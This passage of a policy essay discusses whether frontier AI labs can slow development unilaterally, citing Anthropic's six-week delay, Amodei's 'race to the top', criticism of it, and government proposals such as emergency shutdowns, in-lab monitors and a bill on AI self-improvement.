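Under any version of pacing, a lab that slows down alone takes on all of the disadvantage but removes only part of the risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs as agreeing that they may need to slow down, but none as being in a position to do it alone. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". The day before he announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its latest Gemini model.

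Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company spread to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. This may work for practices that are easy to copy, such as better overseers or publishing risk reports, but it is less likely to work for delays, because a company that delays loses its lead. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, encourages its rivals to do the same, and that its safety practices are still far from adequate.

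Governments could remove much of the disadvantage by making every lab slow down, and they have shown they can act quickly. In 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. But a voluntary accord the labs signed at the White House in September had produced no real enforcement by December, according to VandeHei and Allen, and Congress had passed no new law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would treat AI improving itself as a new category of catastrophic risk.

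Until one of these becomes law, a lab could promise, for example, to wait 60 days after each frontier model as long as its main rivals do the same. Evaluators inside each company could check whether the labs kept the promise. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, so the labs may need the government's help even for this.
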